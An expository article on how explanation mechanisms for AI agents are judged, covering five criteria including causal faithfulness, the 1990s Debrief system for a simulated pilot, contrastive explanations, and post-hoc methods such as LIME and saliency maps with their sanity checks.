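# Criteria for self-explanation mechanisms in AI agents

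## What an explanation mechanism is, and five criteria for judging one

An explanation mechanism is the part of an AI system, or a tool attached to it, that answers the question "Why did you do that?". It turns what happens inside the system, which is mostly long lists of numbers, into something a person can read, such as a sentence or a marked-up picture. The research field that builds these mechanisms is called explainable AI (XAI). In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz of the AI company DeepMind proposed five criteria for judging them: they should be grounded, flexible, minimally interfering, scalable and faithful. Each term has a technical meaning that depends on a few ideas about how an AI agent works.

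### Agents, policies and activations

An agent is an AI system that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action affects what it encounters next. For example, a delivery robot might carry parcels around an office building. Several times a second, it receives a camera image (its observation) and then drives on, turns or stops (its action). At a junction, it turns left, and an employee asks why.

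The camera image shows only the junction, so to deliver anything the robot also needs a record of things out of view: the parcel's destination, the corridors it has already tried, the trolley it passed a minute ago. Its internal state is whatever it carries over from one moment to the next. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose an action from that state. Roy and colleagues write the observation at time *t* as *x*ₜ and the internal state as *m*ₜ. One learned function updates the state, *m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *m*ₜ), and another gives the policy, πₜ = *h*(*m*ₜ). Everything that affects the left turn passes through *m*, so a full account of the turn has to cover both what *m* contained and how *h* produced the policy from it. Much of the trouble with explanation mechanisms comes from covering only one of these.

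The same description fits agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of such an agent as a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and observations. An action may be a call to a search engine or another tool. The paper points out that people often want to know about the run as a whole, such as why the agent abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from an error. The robot's left turn, too, may result from something its camera picked up four minutes earlier on another floor.

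In most current agents, a neural network computes both *f* and *h*. A neural network is a very large formula, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers that are set by training. When an input arrives, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These computed numbers are called activations, and unlike the adjustable numbers, they change with every input. Nobody assigns them a meaning. If activation 212 rises whenever a trolley is near, that is a by-product of training that someone has to discover.

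An engineer can discover such things by watching the robot and noting what occurs together. A stronger method is an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of the system or its input to see what else changes. The engineer might wheel the trolley out of the corridor, or leave it there and overwrite activation 212 with zero. If the robot turns right after the overwrite, activation 212 mattered to the turn. Watching alone could not show this, because activation 212 might rise near trolleys without affecting the wheels.

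### Why the criteria apply to the mechanism

The base system is the robot whose behaviour is in question. The explanation mechanism is whatever produces the answer, and the explanation is the answer, for example "There is a trolley in the right-hand corridor." *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, makes the same distinction in more formal terms. It uses "explanandum" for the thing to be explained, "explanation" for the process of explaining it, and "explanans" for the output of that process.

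The distinction matters when an explanation looks odd. Suppose the robot's answer is "There is a potted plant on the left." The policy may actually steer towards potted plants, in which case the mechanism is working and the robot is faulty, or the policy may be sound and the mechanism faulty. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person cannot tell which is true from the explanation alone. A sensible-looking explanation is no safer, since a faulty mechanism can give a plausible reason for what a faulty policy does.

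Roy and colleagues had a more practical motive for judging mechanisms. Most people who build neural networks don't use explanation techniques at all, which Roy and colleagues attribute largely to the methods' drawbacks: few are general, most reduce performance or are hard to scale up, and their explanations are often not credible. Such drawbacks can't be seen in a single explanation. For example, the software that generates explanations may slow every delivery, even though displaying one on a screen has no effect on delivery times. Roy and colleagues therefore focused more on what a developer would want from the method than on what makes a good explanation.

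### The five criteria

A grounded mechanism gives its explanations in terms that get their meaning from things the user knows, such as "trolley" and "corridor". Even an exact printout of the robot's activations is not grounded, because the user doesn't know what a value of 0.83 for activation 212 means. Grounding usually requires extra data, such as thousands of recorded moments labelled with the trolleys' positions. A grounded explanation can still be false. Chaduvula and colleagues use "grounding" differently, to mean a link between an explanation and observable evidence, such as a log of the agent's actions. An error log full of numeric codes could be grounded in their sense but not in the first sense, which is the one Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz use.

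A flexible mechanism should be able to produce explanations in the form of categories, graphs or sentences, as needed. Ideally, it should also work with any base system, regardless of its inputs, outputs or architecture. A tool that colours in the parts of the camera image that most affected the turn can mark the trolley, but it cannot show that the parcel is late or that the lift was out of order yesterday, because neither fact is in the image.

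Minimal interference means that the mechanism changes the training, running and performance of the base system as little as possible. Suppose the engineers rebuild the robot so that it must first fill in a yes-or-no checklist (trolley on the right, person ahead) and then choose its turn from the checklist alone. The staff member gets a readable answer, but the robot can no longer respond to anything the checklist omits, such as a wet floor, and its deliveries may suffer. Roy and colleagues consider this criterion close to decisive in practice because developers are very unlikely to adopt a method that disrupts performance.

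A scalable mechanism, once developed, works on a network of any size without a matching increase in human labour. An engineer who spends two months tracing by hand which activations lead to left turns may produce an excellent account of this robot, but will have to redo most of the work when the company installs a network ten times larger.

Faithfulness is accuracy about what produced the behaviour. The easiest way to fail this criterion is to build a mechanism that imitates human explainers. For example, engineers could train a text generator on the reasons that human couriers give for their turns. Shown the building plan and the robot's left turn, the generator produces "It was the shorter way". A courier would probably have given the same answer, but the generator has no access to the robot's internal state. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,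 use a similar generator to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Training on human explanations improves plausibility but does not ensure faithfulness. They warn against confusing the two properties and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Unlike gibberish, such an explanation doesn't alert the user that something is wrong.

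All five criteria are matters of degree. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz define measures only for faithfulness, which they say may be the hardest of the five to achieve.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

Their weaker measure, correlational faithfulness, is the degree to which behaviour agrees with the explanation when nobody alters anything. Their stronger measure, causal faithfulness, is the degree to which behaviour follows the explanation when someone changes the explanation's content.

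Suppose the engineers fit the robot with a screen connected to a decoder, a model they have trained to read specified information from another system's internal state. Before each turn, the screen shows either "trolley on the right" or "right-hand corridor clear". Over a hundred mornings, the robot goes left whenever the screen shows a trolley and right whenever it shows a clear corridor, so correlational faithfulness is nearly perfect. Then an engineer intercepts the message "trolley on the right" and changes it to "right-hand corridor clear". The robot still turns left. The screen has no connection back to the policy, so changing the message cannot affect the robot's movement, and causal faithfulness is zero.

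This matters because agreement alone doesn't establish the reason. Suppose the cleaners leave their trolley in the right-hand corridor only on mornings when the lobby lights are on early, and training has produced a policy that turns left whenever the lobby lights are on. The camera picks up the trolley, so it is in the robot's internal state, and the decoder reports it correctly. The screen shows "trolley on the right", but the robot turns left because of the lights. If somebody parks a trolley on the right one afternoon when the lobby is dark, the screen shows the same message, and the robot turns right and hits the trolley. Roy and colleagues make the general point that a decoder reports whether information is present in the internal state, not whether the policy uses it.

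The causal test is strict, because an explanation can score zero and still be true. If a better policy really did respond to trolleys, the screen would show the true reason every time, but overwriting the message would still change nothing, just as pushing the needle of a fuel gauge does not fill the tank. A score of zero shows only that the message has no influence on behaviour. When the score is high, anyone can check the explanation while the agent is working by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz value this check most in situations unlike those of training, where a record of past agreement is a poor guide. To score high, a system needs a route from the explanation back into the behaviour, and their method, Causal Self-Talk, trains an agent to use one.

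### Why the criteria conflict

A developer could already get two or three of the five properties, but getting all five together is difficult. The first difficulty is vocabulary. Training shapes a network's activations to make the policy succeed, and it doesn't reward activations for matching English words. The robot's network might learn a single quantity that the word "crowded" only roughly describes. This quantity could combine a corridor's narrowness, the number of people in it and the time of day, because the combination predicts delay better than any of its parts.

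*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from this mismatch. One of its examples is the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and according to the paper, whatever general concept lay behind it is still not understood. Another example is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers found to track fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. The paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ and does not set out to show it. It also reports an encouraging case, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.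 People can evidently learn some machine concepts, but a member of staff waiting in a corridor for an answer won't make the effort this takes.

A designer who wants readable answers has two options. One is to leave the network alone and translate its activations into words afterwards. The translation can leave something out or pick up the wrong thing, as the screen did, which makes the explanation less faithful. The other is to make the network compute with the readable words themselves, as the checklist does. Faithfulness then takes little extra work, because the robot has nothing else to act on, but the engineers have altered the base system and may have made it worse. Roy and colleagues observe that representations that are good for performance are often at odds with those that are good for explanation.

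The survey of existing techniques shows mostly trade-offs among the five criteria. Doing nothing, and treating the activations as their own explanation, is faithful and scalable and doesn't interfere with the base system, but it lacks grounding and flexibility. Tools that score parts of the input run automatically and leave the base system alone, but they fix the form of the explanation, and experiments have shown some of them to be unfaithful. Networks with built-in readable steps are grounded and faithful, but they interfere with the base system. Dissecting a trained network can in the best case uncover the real causes, but it takes a huge number of human hours and the results are hard to put into ordinary terms. Decoders do well on four of the criteria but fail on faithfulness. The survey is not neutral, since the paper goes on to propose its own technique, but these trade-offs follow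 from how the existing techniques work and don't depend on accepting the proposed replacement.

### Other lists of requirements

The builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisers of earlier decades, had similar lists before neural networks' present success. Most modern lists concern the explanation and its reader. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on robots and other systems that work alongside people, lists five requirements. The US standards agency NIST published four in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Dembinsky and colleagues derived seven by comparing earlier lists. These lists only partly match the five criteria for mechanisms.

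| Criterion for mechanisms | Sreedharan and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Comprehensibility | Meaningful | No close match |
| Flexible | No close match | No close match | No close match |
| Minimally interfering | No close match | No close match | No close match |
| Scalable | No close match | No close match | Efficiency, in part |
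| Faithful | Soundness | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity |
| Not among the five | Customization, communicability, satisfactoriness | Explanation, knowledge limits | Parsimony, plausibility, coverage, continuity, consistency |

Faithfulness is the only criterion on every list, though its name and meaning differ between lists. Sreedharan and colleagues define soundness as a guarantee that the explanation is the reason for the decision, which implies that the decision will change if the stated conditions cease to hold. If a bank's system refuses a loan for lack of collateral, it should approve the loan once the applicant produces collateral. To test the robot for soundness, the engineer wheels the trolley away and sees whether the robot turns right. To test it for causal faithfulness, the engineer leaves the trolley in place and changes the message. The robot with the good policy and the disconnected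 screen passes the soundness test but fails the causal one.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati include user satisfaction in their list, but warn that people can be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they hoped to hear. They advise against training a system to learn which explanations make its users happy. The five criteria leave satisfaction out, which seems like a strength, because a mechanism built to please users would become more like the courier-imitating generator.

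The five criteria also leave out whether an explanation suits its listener, and this omission is harder to defend. A doctor explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to colleagues. A staff member, a repair technician and an accident investigator likewise need different answers about the robot's left turn. Phillips and colleagues treat understanding by the intended audience as a separate principle and note that it trades off against accuracy, since a detailed account may reflect the process well but be useless to a lay reader, while a short, clear one leaves much of the process out. Similarly, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) lists the audience's expertise first among its properties of explanation needs, before completeness and depth. It also includes the "genericity" of a method, which is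 close to flexibility, among its technical constraints.

A flexible mechanism could make tailoring possible, since a system that can produce both graphs and sentences can send each to the right reader, but flexibility does not determine who that reader is or how much detail to give. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz's five criteria omit knowledge limits, the NIST principle that a system should recognise cases outside its design, such as a photograph of an apple sent to a bird classifier. They also do not directly require what Dembinsky and colleagues call consistency, which a mechanism would fail if it gave two different reasons for the same turn when asked twice.

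### The lack of a standard test

Agreement on criteria for a mechanism is less useful without agreement on how to check them. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies selected from 507 search results and found no formal or customary standard for evaluating systems that explain themselves. Researchers mostly picked whatever measure seemed reasonable for their own case. Only 56 of the studies defined explainability, even implicitly, and only 24 fitted the reviewers' own definition of self-explainability, the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime.

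The reviewers also proposed a scale from Level 0, no explanation, to Level 5, where a system can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. A robot that answers only when somebody asks would be at Level 1. At Level 2, a system recognises by itself when its behaviour needs explaining and supplies the explanation. No working system in the review got beyond Level 2; anything higher was a concept with at most a partial prototype. The search ended in April 2025, covered four digital libraries and leaned towards smart homes, vehicles and similar machinery, so the review is a weak guide to recent work on language models. However, the same standard is missing from research on AI models.

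There are too many measures of explanation quality. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly target fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Few of the measures have a threshold for a good score, and the literature directly supports only two of the 41 groups for explanations in natural language, the form most people would want from a robot or a chatbot. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, reports a survey in which 44.1 per cent of practitioners did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation.

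Even well-established measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for three measures of explanations that name or score parts of an input. Two of the three are sufficiency, which is how well the decision holds up when only the named factors remain, and comprehensiveness, which is how much the decision weakens when the named factors are removed. Suppose that a trolley, a "closed" sign and a low battery together give the robot a 90 per cent probability of turning left. The trolley alone gives 80 per cent, but removing it leaves the probability at 90 because the sign and the battery make up for it. The low battery alone gives only 50 per cent, yet removing it lowers the probability to 80. "Because of the trolley" is therefore the more faithful explanation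 by sufficiency, with a loss of 10 points against 40, while "because of the low battery" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, with a drop of 10 points against none.

Neither measure contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what exactly the explanation claims about the system, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. Mathematics alone cannot settle these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the purpose of that rule supports some ways of testing those reasons over others. Causal faithfulness reflects one set of these choices, suited to people who want to test an agent's stated reason by changing it.

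## Debrief: a simulated pilot that replays its own decisions

In 1994, W. Lewis Johnson of the University of Southern California built Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot called TacAir-Soar. TacAir-Soar flew aircraft in military battle simulations, where it had to behave as a human pilot would. Watching it fly was not enough to check this, because its manoeuvres depended on how it assessed the situation and on goals that changed from moment to moment. Human pilots explain their key decisions in a debriefing after each mission. Debrief, described in Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, let users question TacAir-Soar in the same way.

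Debrief finds the reasons for a decision by experiment. It restores the situation in which TacAir-Soar made the decision, removes something from it, and has TacAir-Soar decide again. If the decision changes, Debrief includes the removed item in its explanation.

### Why printing the rules was not enough

TacAir-Soar consists of if-then rules, so Johnson could have printed the ones it used. Earlier expert systems, whose rules came from human specialists, did this. The best known was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections. In a sample consultation from Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is evaluating, which uses the answer to determine the organism's category. A second WHY brings up the rule that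 uses the category to determine its identity. The command HOW traces a fact back to the rules or the user's answers that established it.

These printouts are faithful because they show the rules the program ran. But they were hard to learn from, as William Clancey discovered when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Nobody had put this reason into MYCIN because the program could give good advice without it. The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead students, who would look for a medical reason behind it. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

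Printed code also contains steps that matter only to the computer. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its explanation of how it had checked a patient's thyroid included a record-keeping step that added the patient's condition to a list called "reasons of reduction". The only hint that the dose would fall was a line about setting a factor to 0.67. The program could not explain why the condition called for a lower dose, which Swartout compares to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers could write the explanations by hand instead, but they might later change the program and forget to update the text.

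By the late 1990s, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues treated it as established, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to understand. TacAir-Soar's chain would also have been very long, because more than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run.

### How Debrief works

TacAir-Soar runs on Soar, a general problem-solving program based on a theory of human cognition. Soar represents a situation as a list of named attributes with values, such as an aircraft's intention being "known-hostile". Its rules use these attributes to select an operator, a step such as Employ-Weapons.

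In Johnson's example, TacAir-Soar is on patrol when its radar picks up an unknown aircraft, or bogey. A friendly surveillance plane confirms that the bogey is hostile. TacAir-Soar closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. Debrief then displays a summary of the mission, and the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

Users mark in advance which operators Debrief should be able to explain. Whenever TacAir-Soar applies one of these during the flight, Debrief stores the event along with every attribute that has changed since the last stored event. To answer a question later, it can rebuild the whole situation from these records. A typical run produces several hundred of them.

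To explain the attack, Debrief copies the rebuilt situation, disconnects the copy from the flight simulator and runs TacAir-Soar's own rules on it. The rules should select the Employ-Weapons operator again. Sometimes they don't, because Debrief saves a situation only after TacAir-Soar has selected an operator, and the operator may already have changed the situation by then. In that case, Debrief also recalls the preceding situation and looks for a combination of the two that leads to the original choice.

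Debrief then experiments by removing one attribute at a time and rerunning the decision. If the rules select a different operator, the attribute mattered. If that attribute is an object with attributes of its own, like the bogey, Debrief tests those too. In the example, Debrief uses two reruns to find that the bogey matters and five more to find which facts about it matter. These include that the bogey is known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement permit attacking it, and that TacAir-Soar has chosen a flight path for the interception. Debrief also reports that in a slightly different situation, TacAir-Soar might have flown towards the bogey to reduce the distance.

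The user can then ask why TacAir-Soar believed it had permission to attack. Debrief finds the moment when the belief first appeared, identifies the operator responsible and experiments on that decision in the same way. Its answer is that the bogey was hostile, TacAir-Soar had identified it electronically, and the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

Debrief needs only seven reruns because Soar learns through a mechanism called chunking. When Soar solves a subproblem, it stores the result as a new rule whose conditions include only the features that the result depended on. The first rerun of the attack therefore creates a rule that recognises situations calling for Employ-Weapons. If Debrief removes an irrelevant attribute, this rule still matches and gives the answer immediately, so almost every full rerun identifies an attribute that affected the decision. Debrief can't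 read the rule's conditions directly, since Soar is designed to prevent programs from inspecting their own rules. The stored rules also apply to similar later decisions, so Debrief can explain those with few or no new experiments. Johnson reports that this made explanation faster within a single mission, but had not yet measured the benefit from one mission to the next.

### How strong the evidence is

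Each rerun is an intervention, so Debrief has causal evidence for the factors it lists. It can still miss other factors. Johnson counts a factor as critical if the decision would have been different without it, so Debrief would list neither of two identifications if each was enough on its own to establish that the bogey was hostile. Johnson points out that Debrief may also overlook a decision that depended on the absence of something, unless the programmers record the absence with an explicit value such as "unknown".

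Debrief's finished sentences would score zero on Roy and colleagues' test of causal faithfulness, because editing a sentence on the screen has no effect on the pilot. However, each stated reason corresponds to an attribute, so an engineer can check the reason by changing that attribute and rerunning the decision. This is possible in replay but not during the flight.

Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development. According to Johnson, they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking TacAir-Soar's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. They often wanted to question assertions within an explanation, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. The paper reports no number of participants and no comparison group, so the pilots' reactions are better evidence that they were interested in the explanations than that they benefited from them.

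Debrief also shares a limitation with MYCIN. It can discover that TacAir-Soar relied on confirmation from the surveillance plane, but not why a pilot ought to want confirmation. The people who wrote the rules knew the reason, but the rules can work without containing it.

### The requirements of 1991

Three years before Debrief, Moore and Paris (1991) published nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They based the requirements on studies of how people explain things and on their experience of building systems. The last column of the table gives the criterion for mechanisms, out of the five, that is closest to each requirement.

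| Requirement | Meaning | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Explanations accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning | Faithful |
| Knowledge from multiple sources | The facility draws on definitions, facts about the domain, problem-solving knowledge and a record of the run | No close match |
| Naturalness | Explanations follow normal human patterns of discourse and form a coherent dialogue | No close match |
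| Responsiveness | The facility answers follow-up questions and offers another explanation if the first one fails | No close match |
| Flexibility | It has several strategies for answering the same question | Flexible, in part |
| Sensitivity | Explanations take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem and the earlier dialogue | Grounded, in part |
| Extensibility | Developers can easily add new types of question and new strategies | Flexible, in part |
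| Portability | The built-in strategies suit any domain, and users can add specialised ones | Flexible, in part |
| Adaptive capabilities | The facility improves its strategies and learns new ones from experience | No close match |

Moore and Paris's fidelity criterion rules out prewritten text and requires the facility to compose explanations from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. Debrief goes further by running the problem solver again. Sensitivity overlaps with grounding because a term is useful only if the listener knows it. In one of Moore and Paris's examples, their system defines "generalized variable" while advising a programmer because its record of the user shows that the term is new to that person.

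Nothing in the 1991 list corresponds to minimal interference or scalability. Moore and Paris were working on a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. Developers first wrote down the facts and strategies of a field in abstract form, and the framework then used this material to generate both the working rules and the explanations. This could supply the kind of reason missing from the tetracycline rule, but it required developers to build their systems differently from the start. Barzilay and colleagues report that developers were slow to adopt the framework, probably because the extra work seemed burdensome and did nothing for the system's main task. The criterion of minimal interference reflects the same concern about adoption.

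### "Why this and not that?"

Debrief lists an action that TacAir-Soar might have taken instead, which partly answers the contrastive question of why the agent did one thing and not another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied such questions for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. These agents can explain an action by listing the goals behind it, the beliefs that made it possible and the preferences that decided between options.

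In one example, an agent can get coffee from the office kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague's coffee pods, or from a shop. Asked why it picked up its own card, the agent gives six factors, including its wish for kitchen coffee, the colleague's absence and its preference for the kitchen over the shop. Asked why it did not borrow someone else's card instead, it says only that it had its own card and preferred to use that one. For contrastive questions like this, the method leaves out factors that don't affect the choice between the two options. Across 1,000 randomly generated agent programs, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten factors.

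Winikoff then tested whether people benefited. An online survey drew 161 responses, and Winikoff kept 104 after removing people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third none. In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation includes its goals of making the mix and making pancakes, and its lack of a mixer, while the contrastive one includes only the lack of a mixer.

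People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, against roughly 3 with full explanations. The difference was clearer for the robot (p = 0.009) than for the drone (p = 0.042). When participants saw both versions, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that some explanations contrasted the chosen action with one that participants had not expected. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it.

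Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff guesses that long or complicated explanations put people off. The study was small, made many comparisons and used written descriptions of simple systems, so the weaker results may not replicate. Its software derived both kinds of explanation from the agents' actual plans, so the differences in trust reflect how much the explanations included and how they came across. They don't show which mechanism is more faithful.

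### What replay requires

Debrief's explanations are grounded because programmers gave TacAir-Soar's attributes names that pilots understand. Johnson considered the method easy to transfer because a new agent would need only a description of its attributes and a list of the operators to explain, with no account of how it used them. However, Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, concluded that Debrief's reliance on chunking and other features of Soar kept it from working directly with other systems. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, agreed. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, added that Debrief slowed or otherwise hindered the agent's performance. That would count against it on minimal interference, though they were presenting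 a rival design.

Their alternative was a separate program that reconstructs the agent's reasons from outside, without direct access to its decisions. Van Lent and colleagues kept Debrief's stored situations but dropped the experiments. In their army training game, players could ask a simulated soldier about the platoon's task and its progress, but not why the platoon had to secure a building's perimeter before attacking. The developers also removed explanations of how smaller units behaved, partly because these revealed behaviour that did not follow US Army doctrine.

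More recent work uses replay without depending on Soar. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a driving simulator. To explain a car's manoeuvre, the model can remove another vehicle from the simulation or make it turn at a given moment, then run the scene again. After several rounds, it writes an explanation from the results. Over ten traffic scenarios, this raised the rated correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for all five language models tested, although the rater was itself a language model. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and override what the vehicles do, which a car on a public road doesn't have. Debrief needs less because it replays only the pilot's decision, not the battle.

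An engineer can save a neural network's internal state and reload it later, and researchers can also edit a language model's input and run it again. The main obstacle is that a network lacks TacAir-Soar's labelled attributes. An engineer can delete the bogey's "known-hostile" value from TacAir-Soar in one step, but in a neural network the same belief may be spread over thousands of activations, and nobody has marked which ones.

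## Saliency maps and other explainers applied after training

Post-hoc explainers are methods that work on a finished system from outside, without changing it. Most of them change the input in some way and observe the output, which anyone who can run the network can do even though its internal activations have no labels. The most common are attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its effect on the output. For an image, software can overlay the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map.

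### Scoring the objects in a game frame

Much of this research uses Atari video games, in which a network receives the screen image and picks a joystick move. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made saliency maps for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Their software finds the objects in a frame, paints over one in the background colour, and runs the network again. The object's score is *w* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*ₒ, *a*), where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in frame *s*, and *s*ₒ is the same frame without the object.

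The same subtraction works with probabilities. Suppose an agent moves left with a probability of 0.80, and painting over each object in turn gives these results:

| Object painted over | Probability of moving left | Object's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – |
| Ghost on the right | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| Cherry on the left | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Pellets below | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Lives counter | 0.80 | 0 |

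The ghost contributed most to the move, the pellets made it less likely, and the lives counter made no difference. If there were a second ghost close behind the first, painting over either one might leave the probability at 0.80, and both would then wrongly score zero. Debrief has the same weakness because it also removes one thing at a time.

Other methods work on pixels. A gradient method calculates how much a very small change to each pixel would change the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) instead disturbs part of the image and measures the effect on the output. It reports that the resulting maps improved non-experts' ability to reason about the agents.

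Iyer and colleagues found less benefit. They showed 40 people clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped at a decision, followed by either three screenshots or three saliency maps, and asked them to predict the next move. People with maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and people with screenshots 56.5 per cent, not a significant difference. The maps did help in one trial where the agent had unusual priorities and could either turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In that trial, 75 per cent of people with screenshots wrongly predicted the cherry, while 60 per cent of those with maps correctly predicted the pellets.

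### LIME's local approximation

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes parts of the input in random combinations. To explain an image classifier's output, it divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits these results with a simple formula in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The explanation is the list of these amounts, shortened so that a person can read it.

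LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It fits the simple formula *g* to the classifier *f* by minimising the sum of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies, where *f*(*z*) and *g*(*z*) are the two outputs for a copy *z*. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

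Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back from training, but LIME showed that its prediction for one message relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The flaw was not visible from the accuracy figure, but people could spot it at a glance in LIME's explanation because they knew the word had nothing to do with religion.

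The fitted formula holds only near the input that LIME started from, just as a straight line can follow a curve for only a short distance. In the Ms. Pac-Man frame above, the ghost on the right makes a left move more likely. Once the player eats a power pellet, ghosts become prey for a short time, and the same ghost might make a right move more likely. An explanation of the first frame doesn't show this. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. Even near the starting input, the formula can fail if the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear there. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the random choice of copies also adds some uncertainty.

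### Two early checks on saliency maps

People had mostly judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map depends on the network at all. In the first, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could memorise the training set but only guess on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

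Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. A third group of methods gave mixed results. After several rounds of scrambling, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

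Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined what researchers concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support. Some were nearly impossible to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not "misunderstood" something.

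Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses, which they worded themselves. One came from an idea popular in earlier papers about Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, so researchers had inferred that the agents aim at tunnels. The other two hypotheses came mainly from watching saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

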